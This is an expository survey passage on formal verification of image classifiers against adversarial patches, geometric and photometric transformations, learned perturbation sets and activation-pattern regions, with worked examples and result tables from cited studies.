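Stickers, raindrops and patches of dirt change neighbouring pixels, so scattered specks are a poor model of them. Das and colleagues define a patch set in which an attacker may change everything inside one rectangle of a given size, anywhere in the image. A 2 × 2 patch has only 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, compared with 16 billion sets of four scattered pixels.

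A proof that covers every set of four changed pixels also covers every 2 × 2 patch, because each patch is one of those sets. But four changed pixels in different corners of the image may still fool a classifier that withstands every 2 × 2 patch. The number of patches stays manageable even when each one changes more pixels than few-pixel verifiers can handle. A 10 × 10 patch changes 100 pixels but has only 361 possible positions. Robustness at each position is hard to prove, though, because 100 neighbouring pixels can hide most of a digit, and then the label should perhaps change.

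When an attacker can change several patches at once, there are again too many combinations to check one by one. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into a fixed grid of square groups and lets an attacker change at most k of them. With groups of four pixels, an MNIST digit has 196 groups. A verifier could check all 196 cases in which one group changes, but there are about 2 × 10^16 cases in which ten groups change.

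To avoid listing the cases, Nakagawa and colleagues replace the limit on the number of groups with a limit on the total change. If each changed group may move by an L2 distance of at most ε, every permitted image satisfies

(L2 change in group 1) + (L2 change in group 2) + … ≤ k × ε.

This inequality allows a larger set of images, including some with fainter changes spread over many groups. A proof for the larger set therefore covers the original patches, but a failed proof leaves them undecided. The method also simplifies the network's arithmetic, so proofs remain valid but more of them can fail. On tiny networks with 5 × 5 images, replacing the exact limit with the inequality raised the computed worst-case score by only 0.34% on average and took less than 3% of the time needed with the exact limit.

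On 100 full-size MNIST digits, the method verified 91% for a small network trained to resist attacks, while the best existing method verified 70%. On a larger network, also trained to resist attacks, the figures were 69% and 4%. But when the larger network had ordinary training, the method verified 69% and two existing methods verified 84%. The existing methods let the change spread across the whole image, so the comparison is partly between different perturbation sets. Each proof rules out a change to only one specified wrong label.

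The patches in these tests are also very faint. In the 91% result, ε is 0.1, so an attacker could change one pixel by 0.1 or all four pixels of a group by 0.05. Putting a white 2 × 2 sticker on a black background is a change of 2 in L2 distance, 20 times ε. The proofs therefore don't cover an opaque sticker, even one that fits the grid exactly.

Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid may not match the shapes of real patches. For 2 × 2 groups, only 196 of the 729 possible patch positions line up with the grid. The other 533 overlap two or four groups, so a proof for one changed group does not cover them. Allowing four changed groups would cover every position, but it would also allow four separate patches. The classifier might fail on those even if it withstands any single patch.

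## Perturbations that correspond to real changes in the picture

A speck or a sticker changes part of a picture, but fading light, a shaking hand or a tilted camera changes nearly all of it. Formulas can describe many of these changes with only a few adjustable numbers. A parametrised transformation T takes an image x and a parameter θ, which may be one number or several, and returns the changed image T(x, θ). If T is rotation, for example, θ is the angle. The user chooses T and a range Θ for the parameter, and the verifier tries to prove that

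for every θ in Θ, f(T(x, θ)) = f(x).

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, state the claim in this form, which they note includes norm balls. For a ball, θ contains one number per pixel, and T adds these numbers to the image. A ball around an MNIST digit therefore has 784 parameters, whereas a rotation has one.

The range Θ replaces the radius and is easier for a person to judge. With a single parameter, someone can step through the images from one end of the range to the other and stop where a 6 starts to look doubtful, which nobody can do for a 784-dimensional ball.

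### A thin set that reaches far

As a single parameter θ varies, T(x, θ) traces a curve through image space. With two parameters, the images form a surface. A curve or surface has no volume in 784-dimensional space, so random draws from a norm ball practically never land on it.

Points on the curve can still be far from x. If a white vertical stroke on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, is shifted sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. The shifted image is then at an L2 distance of 6.3 from the original and an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible.

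In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pixel in a picture of a traffic sign that goes from black to white and then to grey as the camera turns by up to ten degrees. They describe natural images as a thin, curved surface in the space of all pixel grids. A small norm ball around a photograph contains a little of this surface and a lot of noise, while rotations and changes of viewpoint move the image along the surface and soon out of the ball. A large enough ball might contain the transformed images, but Durand and colleagues expect the bounds over it to be too loose to prove anything.

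The difficulty of verifying such a set depends on its shape. Changing the brightness or blur of a fixed image moves it along a straight line in pixel space, except where pixel values are clipped at black or white. Rotating the image moves it along a curve with bends and corners.

### Brightness and contrast as an extra layer

Multiplying every pixel by a number α changes the contrast, and adding a number β changes the brightness. The changed image is

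x′ = clip(αx + β),

where clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

The verifier works on one fixed image x, so αx + β is linear in α and β. We can therefore add a layer before the classifier to compute every pixel from α and β, with the original pixel values as the weights on α. ReLU units can then clip each pixel to [0, 1], because clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). The result is an ordinary network with two inputs instead of 784, which a standard verifier can check over a rectangle of α and β values.

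The extra layer preserves the relationship between the pixels. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.6, β is 0, and α ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The first pixel then ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and the second from 0.3 to 0.9, but the second is always three times the first. A box in which the two ranges are independent also contains the pair (0.3, 0.3), even though no value of α in the range makes the two pixels equal.

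A simple interval method would lose this tie again, because it computes a separate interval for each pixel right after the new layer. Methods that write each bound as a linear function of α keep the tie. Any method can recover most of it by splitting the range of α. For example, when α is between 0.9 and 1.0, the intervals are only 0.18 to 0.20 and 0.54 to 0.60. Ten pieces of this width cover the whole range of α, whereas halving the range of each of 784 independent pixels would give 2^784 pieces.

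### Blur as a straight line

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using a grid of weights called a kernel. In a 3 × 3 box blur, all nine weights are 1/9. A 3 × 3 kernel for diagonal camera shake has weights of 1/3 in the centre and in two opposite corners, and 0 elsewhere. The identity kernel has a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere, so it leaves the image unchanged.

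Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, connect the identity kernel I to a blur kernel P with one parameter z, which runs from 0 to 1:

K(z) = (1 − z) × I + z × P.

For the diagonal shake, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the two corner weights are z/3. Each new pixel is a sum of old pixels multiplied by these weights, and the old pixels are fixed, so the whole image is linear in z:

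x′ = x + z × (fully blurred x − x).

If a pixel is 0.9 and its two diagonal neighbours are 0.3 and 0, the fully blurred value is 0.4, and the pixel follows the line 0.9 − 0.5z. The software computes the fully blurred image once and encodes the line in an extra layer whose only input is z. The software needs no approximation until it reaches the classifier itself.

Brückner and Lomuscio tested this with the verifier Venus, using box blur, sharpening and camera shake at four angles. One group of tests had 45 cases on small MNIST networks. Another had 50 on ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters, which they trained on CIFAR-10. Venus settled every one of these cases within the limit of 30 minutes. With 3 × 3 kernels at full strength, it proved between 42 and 45 of the MNIST cases for each type of change. With 9 × 9 kernels the results depended strongly on the type:

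| Change, 9 × 9 kernel at full strength | MNIST cases proved (of 45) | ResNet18 cases proved (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 43 | 40 |
| Camera shake at 90° | 36 | 17 |
| Camera shake at 0° | 26 | 19 |
| Camera shake at 45° | 16 | 17 |
| Camera shake at 135° | 13 | 21 |
| Box blur | 9 | 10 |

A 9 × 9 box blur averages over almost a third of the width of an MNIST digit, so some of its 36 counterexamples may be images that people can't read either. The results for different shake angles are more informative. A user who checked only 90° would think much better of the MNIST networks than one who checked 135°.

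Brückner and Lomuscio also ran an earlier method that covers every 3 × 3 kernel with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values among its neighbours. Across four groups of networks, Venus proved none of the 197 cases and found counterexamples in 196. On the same 45 MNIST cases, it had proved at least 42 for each specific kernel, so most of these counterexamples don't come from any of the six named changes. Many probably don't come from any kernel, since a kernel has to apply the same weights across the whole picture.

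Images partway along the straight line are not fully realistic. The halfway image is an equal mixture of the sharp photograph and the fully blurred one, like a double exposure, whereas a camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter smear. To cover smears of three, five, seven and nine pixels, the user has to verify four separate lines.

### Why rotation needs bounds on each pixel

To compute a pixel of a rotated image, the software turns the pixel's position back by the angle θ and looks up what was there in the original. The position usually falls between four pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of them, giving more weight to the nearer ones. This is bilinear interpolation. If the position is a fraction a of the way across from the left pair to the right pair, and a fraction b of the way up from the lower pair to the upper pair, the new value is

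(1 − a)(1 − b) × lower left + a(1 − b) × lower right + (1 − a)b × upper left + ab × upper right.

The value isn't linear in θ, because the position depends on the sine and cosine of θ and the formula multiplies a by b. The value's slope also changes abruptly where the position crosses into a new group of four pixels.

According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), a tool called Semantify-NN builds these steps into extra layers as well, while another, DeepG, computes linear bounds for each pixel over the range of the parameter. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified geometric robustness* that DeepG is more precise because it treats the transformation as a single function from the angle to the pixel value. Approximating the sine, the cosine and each later operation separately adds an error at every step.

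### A rotated stroke

A long white vertical stroke, one pixel wide on a black background, is simple enough to work out by hand. Rotate it clockwise about a point in its middle. Let A be the pixel on the stroke five rows above that point, and B its right-hand neighbour. At first A is white and B is black. Turning their positions back by θ gives

A = 1 − 5 sin θ (or 0 if this is negative), and B = 1 − |cos θ − 5 sin θ|.

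The formula for B holds up to 22.6°, after which B stays black.

| Angle | 0° | 5° | 10° | 11.3° | 15° | 20° | 22.6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0 |

Suppose the user wants to cover rotations from 0° to 11.3°. As the stroke moves from A to B, the two values always add up to between 1.00 and 1.02. A box of per-pixel bounds only limits A to between 0.02 and 1 and B to between 0 and 1. It therefore allows both to be almost black, which leaves a gap in the stroke, or both to be white, which doubles its width. The same happens in every row further from the centre, so the box contains an image in which both ends of the stroke have disappeared. If the classifier gives this shortened stroke a new label, the verifier reports a counterexample, which is a false alarm because no rotation shortens a stroke.

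Linear bounds avoid this. The verifier encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines that depend on θ, and both pixels share the same θ. From 0° to 11.3°, the curves for A and B are so nearly straight that the lines can stay within about 0.01 of them. B therefore has to be high when A is low, which excludes the gap from the set. A box is the special case in which the lines are horizontal.

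Single-line bounds can be loose over a wider range. From 0° to 22.6°, B goes from black to white and back to black. A line above this curve must reach at least 1 in the middle, and a line below it must be at most 0 at both ends, so the area between the best two lines is as large as the area of the box. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replace each line with several segments. With two segments, the upper bound can rise and fall with B, which cuts the area in half.

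Even so, the set contains broken strokes. The segments have to enclose a convex region, one without dents, so the lower bound can't follow B up to its peak. At 11.3°, where B should be white, the bounds allow any value from 0 to 1. Splitting the range at 11.3° solves this because each half of the curve is almost straight. But the verifier then has to run twice, and a transformation with several parameters needs many more pieces. For that reason, Batten and colleagues preferred tighter bounds to splitting.

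### What tighter bounds achieve

Batten and colleagues compared single-line bounds with two-segment bounds on 50 MNIST digits, using the same verifier and a limit of 30 minutes per digit. Some of their results follow, as percentages of the 50 digits.

| Network and transformation | Proved, single lines | Proved, two segments | Counterexample, single lines | Counterexample, two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
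| Two layers, shear of 0.2 | 20 | 26 | 80 | 74 |
| Six layers, rotation of 15° | 0 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| Convolutional, rotation of 10° | 20 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Convolutional, shift of 0.15 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 0 |

A shear slants the picture like italic type. In the first row, the verifier reached a verdict on all 50 digits with both kinds of bounds, and the tighter bounds changed three from "counterexample" to "proved". The proofs cover every real shear in the range, so the three earlier counterexamples were false alarms caused by the looser bounds.

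In the second row, the verifier ran out of time on most digits with single lines. Tighter bounds let it finish more of them, usually with a counterexample. Two-segment bounds still include some images that aren't rotations, so a counterexample needs a check. The error is real if the classifier's label changes when the user rotates the original image by the counterexample's angle.

Tighter bounds help less when the user splits the range anyway. In another test, Batten and colleagues divided a 30-degree rotation into ten parts. They verified 90.8% of the MNIST digits with single lines and 92.9% with two segments. DeepG had verified 87.8% with single lines, so more than half of the total gain came from the better verifier. For CIFAR-10 photographs under a combined small rotation and shear, DeepG verified 54.2%, while Batten and colleagues verified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two segments.

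All these methods must also ensure that their lines are valid at every angle. DeepG samples some angles and fits a line below the pixel's values there. It then works out how far the curve could dip below the line between samples, and lowers the line by that amount. Wu and colleagues also reasoned from a maximum rate of change, but applied it to whole classifiers. It is much easier to use here because the rate depends on the rotation formula and the pixel values, which are known, and not on the network. In the example, B never changes by more than 0.09 per degree. With samples one degree apart, its value is always within 0.045 of the nearest sample, so lowering a horizontal line by 0.045 makes it valid at every angle.

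DeepG repeats this step with ever smaller intervals, which is slow. Super-DeepG, by Cohen, Ducoffe and co-authors, replaces the repetition with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It is up to 526 times as fast, which makes it practical to split the range of angles into more pieces. Durand and colleagues extend the two-segment method to views of a flat object, such as a road sign, from a moving camera. Their formulas divide by depth, so they must also handle angles at which the depth approaches zero and the rate of change grows without bound.

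### Testing every distinct result

Some transformations don't need bounds, because a digital image can take only finitely many values. There are infinitely many angles between −2° and 2°, but many of them produce exactly the same grid of pixels. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, finds one parameter value for each distinct image and runs the classifier on every one of those images.

For rotation, VeriVis rounds each position to the nearest pixel instead of interpolating. As the angle grows, a pixel's position moves along a circle, and the rounded position changes only when it crosses a line midway between two rows or columns. VeriVis lists the angles at which this happens for any pixel. Between consecutive angles in the list, the image stays the same. In the stroke example, pixel A stays white up to 5.7° and then turns black in one step.

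The number of distinct results varies widely. These are the maximum counts for a 224 × 224 image:

| Transformation | Range | Distinct results |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | three directions | 3 |
| Box blur | kernels from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 | 9 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 grey levels | 200 |
| Contrast | gain of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 in both directions | 250,000 |

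If the classifier gives the original label to every image on the list, it is robust for that photograph and transformation. This holds for any network, and VeriVis uses only the network's outputs, so Pei and colleagues could test commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon as well as large public networks. For VGG-19, which is similar to VGG-16, checking all the rotations of one photograph took about 12 minutes on a laptop, and checking all the brightness levels took five seconds.

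Even manipulations with only three or four settings changed the label of most photographs. Of the 100,000 test images, MobileNet, a compact ImageNet classifier, classified 70.7% correctly but kept its label under all three reflections on only 32.8%. It kept its label on 34.6% under all four settings of erosion, which spreads the dark areas of a picture.

A proof by enumeration depends on the rounding rule. With bilinear interpolation, pixel A passes through about 250 grey levels between white and black instead of changing once, so the list of distinct images is far longer. A camera that tilts records the scene afresh rather than rotating a stored grid, so the new pixel values may not match any image on the list. Bounds on interpolated pixels have a similar limitation, since interpolation is also only a model of what a camera would record.

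### Errors between the angles on a grid

People often test robustness to rotation by trying a few evenly spaced angles. Unlike full enumeration, this doesn't guarantee that the classifier is robust at the angles in between. Testing every half degree from −2° to 2° gives nine images, while VeriVis may need more than 95,000. Those nine images would miss an error that occurs only between 0.6° and 0.9°.

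With the stroke, for example, pixel B is black at 0° and again at 22.6°, so a tester who tries only those two angles never sees it white. The nine test points of Huang and colleagues missed an error in the same way.

Whether a coarse grid is good enough depends on how the errors are distributed. On the photograph Pei and colleagues show for box blur, MobileNet gave the wrong label for every kernel above a certain size, so testing the largest kernel would have revealed the problem. For brightness, they found correct and incorrect settings mixed together with no obvious pattern. A search that followed the network's gradient also missed many of the brightness errors, and enumeration found up to 64.8 times as many as that search did.

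### Changes that nobody put on the list

The main objection to parametrised transformations is that somebody has to choose them in advance. A proof for rotation, blur and brightness doesn't cover raindrops on the lens. Separate proofs for each change may also leave out combinations, such as a stop sign that is both tilted and darkened.

Pei and colleagues tested combinations of blur, brightness changes and shifts on MobileNet. They found more errors than the product of the error counts for the separate changes, and concluded that combinations cause new errors. The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison supports it only weakly. In their main tests, MobileNet failed on average at about 23 of 200 brightness levels and about four of nine blur settings, and the product of the unrounded averages is 86. If all the brightness errors persisted under each of the nine blurs, the combinations would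 produce about 209 errors without any new kind of failure.

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, offer stronger evidence. They point out that the line from a sharp image to one blurred at 0° contains no image blurred at 30°, and that all the weights along it have to change in fixed proportion. Their tool, VeriDou, gives each kernel weight its own parameter. It can also let every pixel vary independently by up to 0.04, to represent sensor noise on top of the blur. Both changes fit into one extra layer. For blur at 0°, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier, the outcomes in 300 cases were:

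| Perturbation set | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line from sharp to blurred | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Separate parameter for each weight | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Separate parameters and pixel noise | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The share of cases proved fell from 56% to 17%. In another test, with 270 cases, α,β-CROWN proved 189 when it checked blur at only 0°, 15° and 30°, and 98 when the weights could vary enough to cover all the angles in between.

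Some of the extra counterexamples are not missed errors, because independent weights needn't add up to 1 or lie along a line. In one kernel that Duong and colleagues use to cover angles from 0° to 45°, eleven weights can each be as large as 1/5, so their sum can reach 2.2. That would more than double the brightness of an evenly lit area, which a camera shake can't do. Duong and colleagues report that the counterexamples stay visually close to the originals, with structural similarity scores of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. People would probably still give many of them the original label, but this similarity doesn't show that a camera could produce them. The experiment also doesn't test ordinary blur together with noise, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from combining the two and how much from the freer kernels.

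Users can include combinations in the set by giving T several parameters, but this multiplies the number of results to check. On the counts above, rotation and brightness together produce about 19 million distinct results for one photograph. At the speed VeriVis reached on VGG-19, checking them all would take about 31 hours, and adding contrast would raise that to more than a century. Methods that use bounds don't have to check each result separately, but they have to split a multidimensional range, and their bounds become looser as the parameters interact.

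Adding pixel noise to every transformed image, as VeriDou does for blur, also helps by widening the thin curve into a tube that includes small changes nobody described. Larger undescribed changes remain outside the tube, such as a raindrop or a patch of snow, which changes some pixels by far more than 0.04.

Users can often write formulas for other changes. To imitate fog, Pei and colleagues smoothed a fog-like mask by different amounts and laid it over the photograph. With this transformation, VeriVis found hundreds of wrong answers in MobileNet, in Google's image service and in a network that steers a car. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and this method uses the same mask for every photograph, regardless of how far away the objects are. A proof for this transformation would cover only fog that the formula can produce. Generative models learn from photographs how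 scenes vary, so they offer a way to include such changes without a handwritten formula.

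## Neighbourhoods taken from data or from the network itself

A user who can't write a formula for snow or changing light may still have photographs that show it. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter train a neural network on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a changed version, such as one room under two lamps. The network learns how to change an image, and its outputs form the perturbation set.

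### Learning changes from pairs of images

This network, the generator g, takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called the hidden code, and returns a changed image g(z, x). Different codes produce different changes.

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks that train together. The encoder sees both images of a pair and proposes codes for the change. The decoder tries to redraw the changed image from the original and a code. The prior network sees only the original and predicts which codes are likely, as a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises the encoder for proposing codes that the prior network considers unlikely. Afterwards, the decoder serves as the generator, and the perturbation set is

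S(x) = {g(μ(x) + σ(x)u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε},

where u is the distance of the code from the mean, in units of the spread.

Wong and Kolter prove that if the redrawing error and the penalty are both small for a pair, some code within a known radius reproduces the changed image with a small error. They add that real autoencoders may not reach the limit at which this error is zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the condition in terms of the population-level loss, the average over all pairs that could occur. Users can only estimate that average from the pairs they have, so an estimate from pairs collected in summer does not measure the loss on snowy images.

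The theorem also allows a gap between a real changed image and its closest match in the set. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, the average error was 0.005 for the closest match, against 0.029 for a random member of the set. If these are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, a colour value in the closest match is typically off by about 0.07, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. A classifier could therefore assign the same label to every generated image and still misclassify the real one.

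### Verifying the generator and the classifier together

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, feed the generator's output into the classifier. The verifier then treats the two as a single network whose only variable input is the hidden code, and it checks a ball of codes instead of a ball of images.

Generators usually end in sigmoid units, which map any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, but many verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they check whether its values lie on the real curves. If not, they add bounds with two straight segments that exclude it and run the verifier again. For one generator and classifier trained on MNIST, repeating this step raised the average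 provable radius for shear from 0.139 to 0.157.

They then tested ordinarily trained classifiers on the first 100 images that each classified correctly. These are some of the numbers proved robust:

| Dataset and learned change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
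| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The same radius can allow a large change to one image and a small change to another, because the spread σ(x) depends on the image and the generator. The radii are also small compared with the variation that the generator has learned. If the code is a single number, only 8% of the prior network's distribution lies within 0.1 of the mean, and 38% within 0.5. The shares are lower for longer codes. The theorem needs a ball that contains most of the distribution, but even the proofs at radius 0.5 cover less than half of it.

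The ball is also centred on the average change, not on the original image. If a generator was trained on photographs with thin, medium and thick fog, a small ball around that average may contain only medium fog.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. In the extreme case, if the generator ignored its code and always returned the original image, every classifier would pass. When verification fails, a person can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but they cannot tell from a proof which changes the generator never learned.

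The classifier's training greatly affects the results. In another MNIST test at radius 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% for an ordinarily trained classifier and 86.6% for one trained with images from a generative model. Part of that gain may come from the classifier's familiarity with generated images rather than with the real change.

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of this kind, in which a generator that shears digits feeds an MNIST classifier. The team behind the verifier Marabou proposed it, and Ladner and colleagues describe it in the same way as *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). Shear has a simple formula, and Batten and colleagues verified robustness to it without a generator. The benchmark therefore tests whether verifiers can handle a generator, but not whether a generator can capture a change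 that has no formula.

### Changing named features

People can rarely interpret a hidden code. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use generators with an extra layer that represents named concepts, such as the visible features of a bird. They can shift the hidden code, which they call a geometric change, or switch a few concepts between present and absent.

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies and gives a guarantee for each type of change. Adding Gaussian noise to the hidden code gives an L2 radius in code space. Switching each concept at random with a fixed probability gives a whole number Δ such that changing Δ or fewer concepts cannot alter the vote.

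A neighbourhood defined by "any two features may change" is much easier to understand than one defined by a radius of 0.1 in code space. But people tell bird species apart by their features, so changing two of them may turn the bird into another species. A classifier that keeps the original label would then be wrong, as some MNIST classifiers were inside large norm balls.

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one that first predicts the concepts and then derives the label from them. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the ordinary classifier generally had the larger certified radii in code space. In a separate test with deliberate attacks, the concept-based classifier withstood changes to the code better than the ordinary one, but changes to the concepts worse. Which classifier looks more robust therefore depends on the manipulation set and the test method. On an easier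 dataset with ten classes, both smoothed classifiers stayed at 100% accuracy at every level of noise in the code, so that test did not show which was more robust.

All the test images came from generators. Zhang and colleagues kept only the images on which the two classifiers agreed, and used the shared answer as the correct label. This removes every image that only one classifier gets wrong, and counts a mistake as correct when both classifiers make it.

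### Shaping the noise by similar images

Ordinary smoothing adds equally strong noise in every direction and certifies a ball. Niazi and colleagues instead estimate from similar images how a picture tends to vary, and shape the noise accordingly. For each image x, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the 500 stored images closest to x in L2 distance.
2. Compute the covariance of these neighbours, which gives the main directions in which they differ and the variance λ along each.
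3. Add Gaussian noise to x along these directions only, with standard deviation σ√λ in each.
4. Run the classifier on the noisy copies, and compute r = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) from a lower limit p_A on the winning label's share.

The formula in the last step assumes equal noise in all directions. Niazi and colleagues meet this condition by whitening, or dividing the coordinate along each direction by √λ. The noise is then equal in every retained direction, so the usual proof applies and certifies a ball of radius r in the new coordinates. Undoing the division turns the ball into an ellipsoid that extends r√λ from x along each direction. If r is 1 and the variances λ along two directions are 4 and 0.01, the ellipsoid extends 2 along the first and 0.1 along the second.

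The main image test used a classifier that predicts whether the person in a celebrity portrait is smiling. At σ = 1, the method certified 86% of 100 test images, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. An image counts as certified if the answer is correct and the certified radius is above zero.

The comparison at equal σ is uneven because ordinary smoothing adds far more noise. At σ = 1, the typical L2 length of its noise was 388, compared with 60 for the new method. Niazi and colleagues therefore added two versions with noise of the same overall size as theirs. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

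| σ | Ordinary smoothing | Same size, all directions | Same size, retained directions only | Noise shaped by neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

The value falls to 45% when the smoothed classifier labels nearly every portrait "not smiling". At σ = 0.5, the new method improves on ordinary smoothing by 46 points, 35 of which come from reducing the size of the noise. At σ = 1, the improvement is 41 points, and most of it, 35 points, comes from confining the noise to the retained directions. Reducing the size of the noise adds only two points, and scaling it by the variance in each direction adds the other four.

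The certificate offers no protection in the directions left out. Each portrait has 150,528 colour values, but the neighbours supply at most 500 directions, and the ellipsoid has no thickness in any of the others. Changing a single colour value by one level therefore almost certainly takes the image out of the ellipsoid, and a second photograph of the same face would practically never lie inside it. The certificate covers blends of the differences among the neighbours, but not those blends with ordinary camera noise added. A little extra noise in every direction would give the ellipsoid some thickness and leave the proof intact, though it might lower the accuracy.

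The ellipsoid can also contain images whose correct label differs from that of x, because the method picks neighbours by their distance from x, whether or not they are smiling. Niazi and colleagues report that the shaped noise alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, which they present as a sign that the noise is meaningful. But if a smile detector's certificate for a smiling face extends to a face that no longer smiles, it guarantees that the detector will mislabel the second face.

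Using the certificate after deployment is also difficult, because it holds only if the noise keeps the shape computed for x. A system that receives a changed image z has no access to x. If it looks up the neighbours of z instead, it uses differently shaped noise and therefore a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate for x doesn't cover. Niazi and colleagues say they hold the noise fixed, and they cite earlier work showing that input-dependent noise can invalidate the guarantee. Ordinary smoothing avoids this by using the same noise for every image.

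The shape of the ellipsoid also depends on the stored images. Using too few neighbours makes the estimated directions unreliable, while using too many brings in images that don't closely resemble x. Between 250 and 750 neighbours generally worked best for the portraits. Niazi and colleagues expect L2 distance to be a poorer guide for natural photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

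### Regions defined by active units

Geng and colleagues derive the region from the classifier. Their norm balls could not cover a particular handwritten 1 because it lies at an L∞ distance of 0.5294 from the nearest training image, and that image has a counterexample only 0.2 away. However, the handwritten 1 and the training image, which is also a 1, activate many of the same units in the network.

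A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive. To build an activation pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run the network on all training images of that digit and count how often each unit is active. With a threshold of 0.99, the pattern requires a unit to be active if it was active for at least 99% of the images, and inactive if it was active for at most 1%. The pattern leaves all other units free. In a small example with six units, eight of the ten points in one class produce the states + − − + − +, where + means active and − means inactive, and the other two produce + + − + − +. With a threshold of 1.00, the pattern leaves the second unit free and fixes the other five.

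An image follows the pattern if every fixed unit is in the required state. The region consists of all such images, with no limit on distance. Fixing a unit also makes verification easier, because the verifier no longer has to consider both of the unit's states.

For the digit 1 and a threshold of 0.99, Marabou proved that the network gives the label 1 to every possible image that follows the pattern. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 MNIST test images of the digit 1. Geng and colleagues' abstract describes this as covering 84% of the data on MNIST, but they show such a proof only for the digit 1. Even so, norm balls of radius 0.05 around all the training images cover none of these test images.

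The threshold controls how many images the region contains:

| Threshold | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | Test images of other digits that follow it | Test images of any digit that follow their own digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | 778 |

Lowering the threshold fixes more units, so fewer images follow the pattern. At 1.00, the region for the digit 1 is too large for a proof. Within L∞ distance 0.2 of the training image above, Marabou found images that follow the pattern but that the network labels 0, 2, 8 or 9. An image can also follow the patterns of two digits at this threshold. Geng and colleagues proved that at 0.99 no image can follow the patterns of any two digits.

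### Whether the region leaves out the network's own errors

A network's label depends on which of its units are active. If the network misclassifies a handwritten 1 as an 8, its units were probably active in much the same pattern as for an 8, so the image does not follow the pattern for 1. A region defined by the pattern for 1 may therefore exclude the errors that a user wants to find.

Every image in the proved pattern's region gets the label 1, so any handwritten 1 that the network misreads must lie outside it. A norm ball with a successful proof contains no errors either, but the user can fix its radius before looking at the network, and an error inside then refutes the claim. With an activation pattern, the user can lower the threshold until the region excludes the error. Lowering it from 1.00 to 0.99 did this for the digit 1, and also removed 165 genuine test images.

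An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows the problem more directly, although they present it as a success. They took seven MNIST cases with known counterexamples from the 2021 verification competition and required every altered image to follow the activation pattern as well as lie within the norm ball. With a threshold of 0.99, all seven images became provably robust at radius 0.05, and six at radius 0.3.

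The network hadn't changed and still misclassified the known counterexamples. The claims became provable because those images didn't follow the activation pattern, so the claims no longer covered them. People would almost certainly still read the original digits at radius 0.05, which is far below the 0.3 at which Tramèr and colleagues found changed labels. The claims therefore missed real errors, and the objection holds for this use of activation patterns.

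Geng and colleagues also suggest that a verified pattern could serve as a certificate for individual predictions. The user runs the network on a new image and checks whether the image follows the pattern for the predicted digit. The proof adds little here, because it only shows that the pattern always leads to a label the user has already seen.

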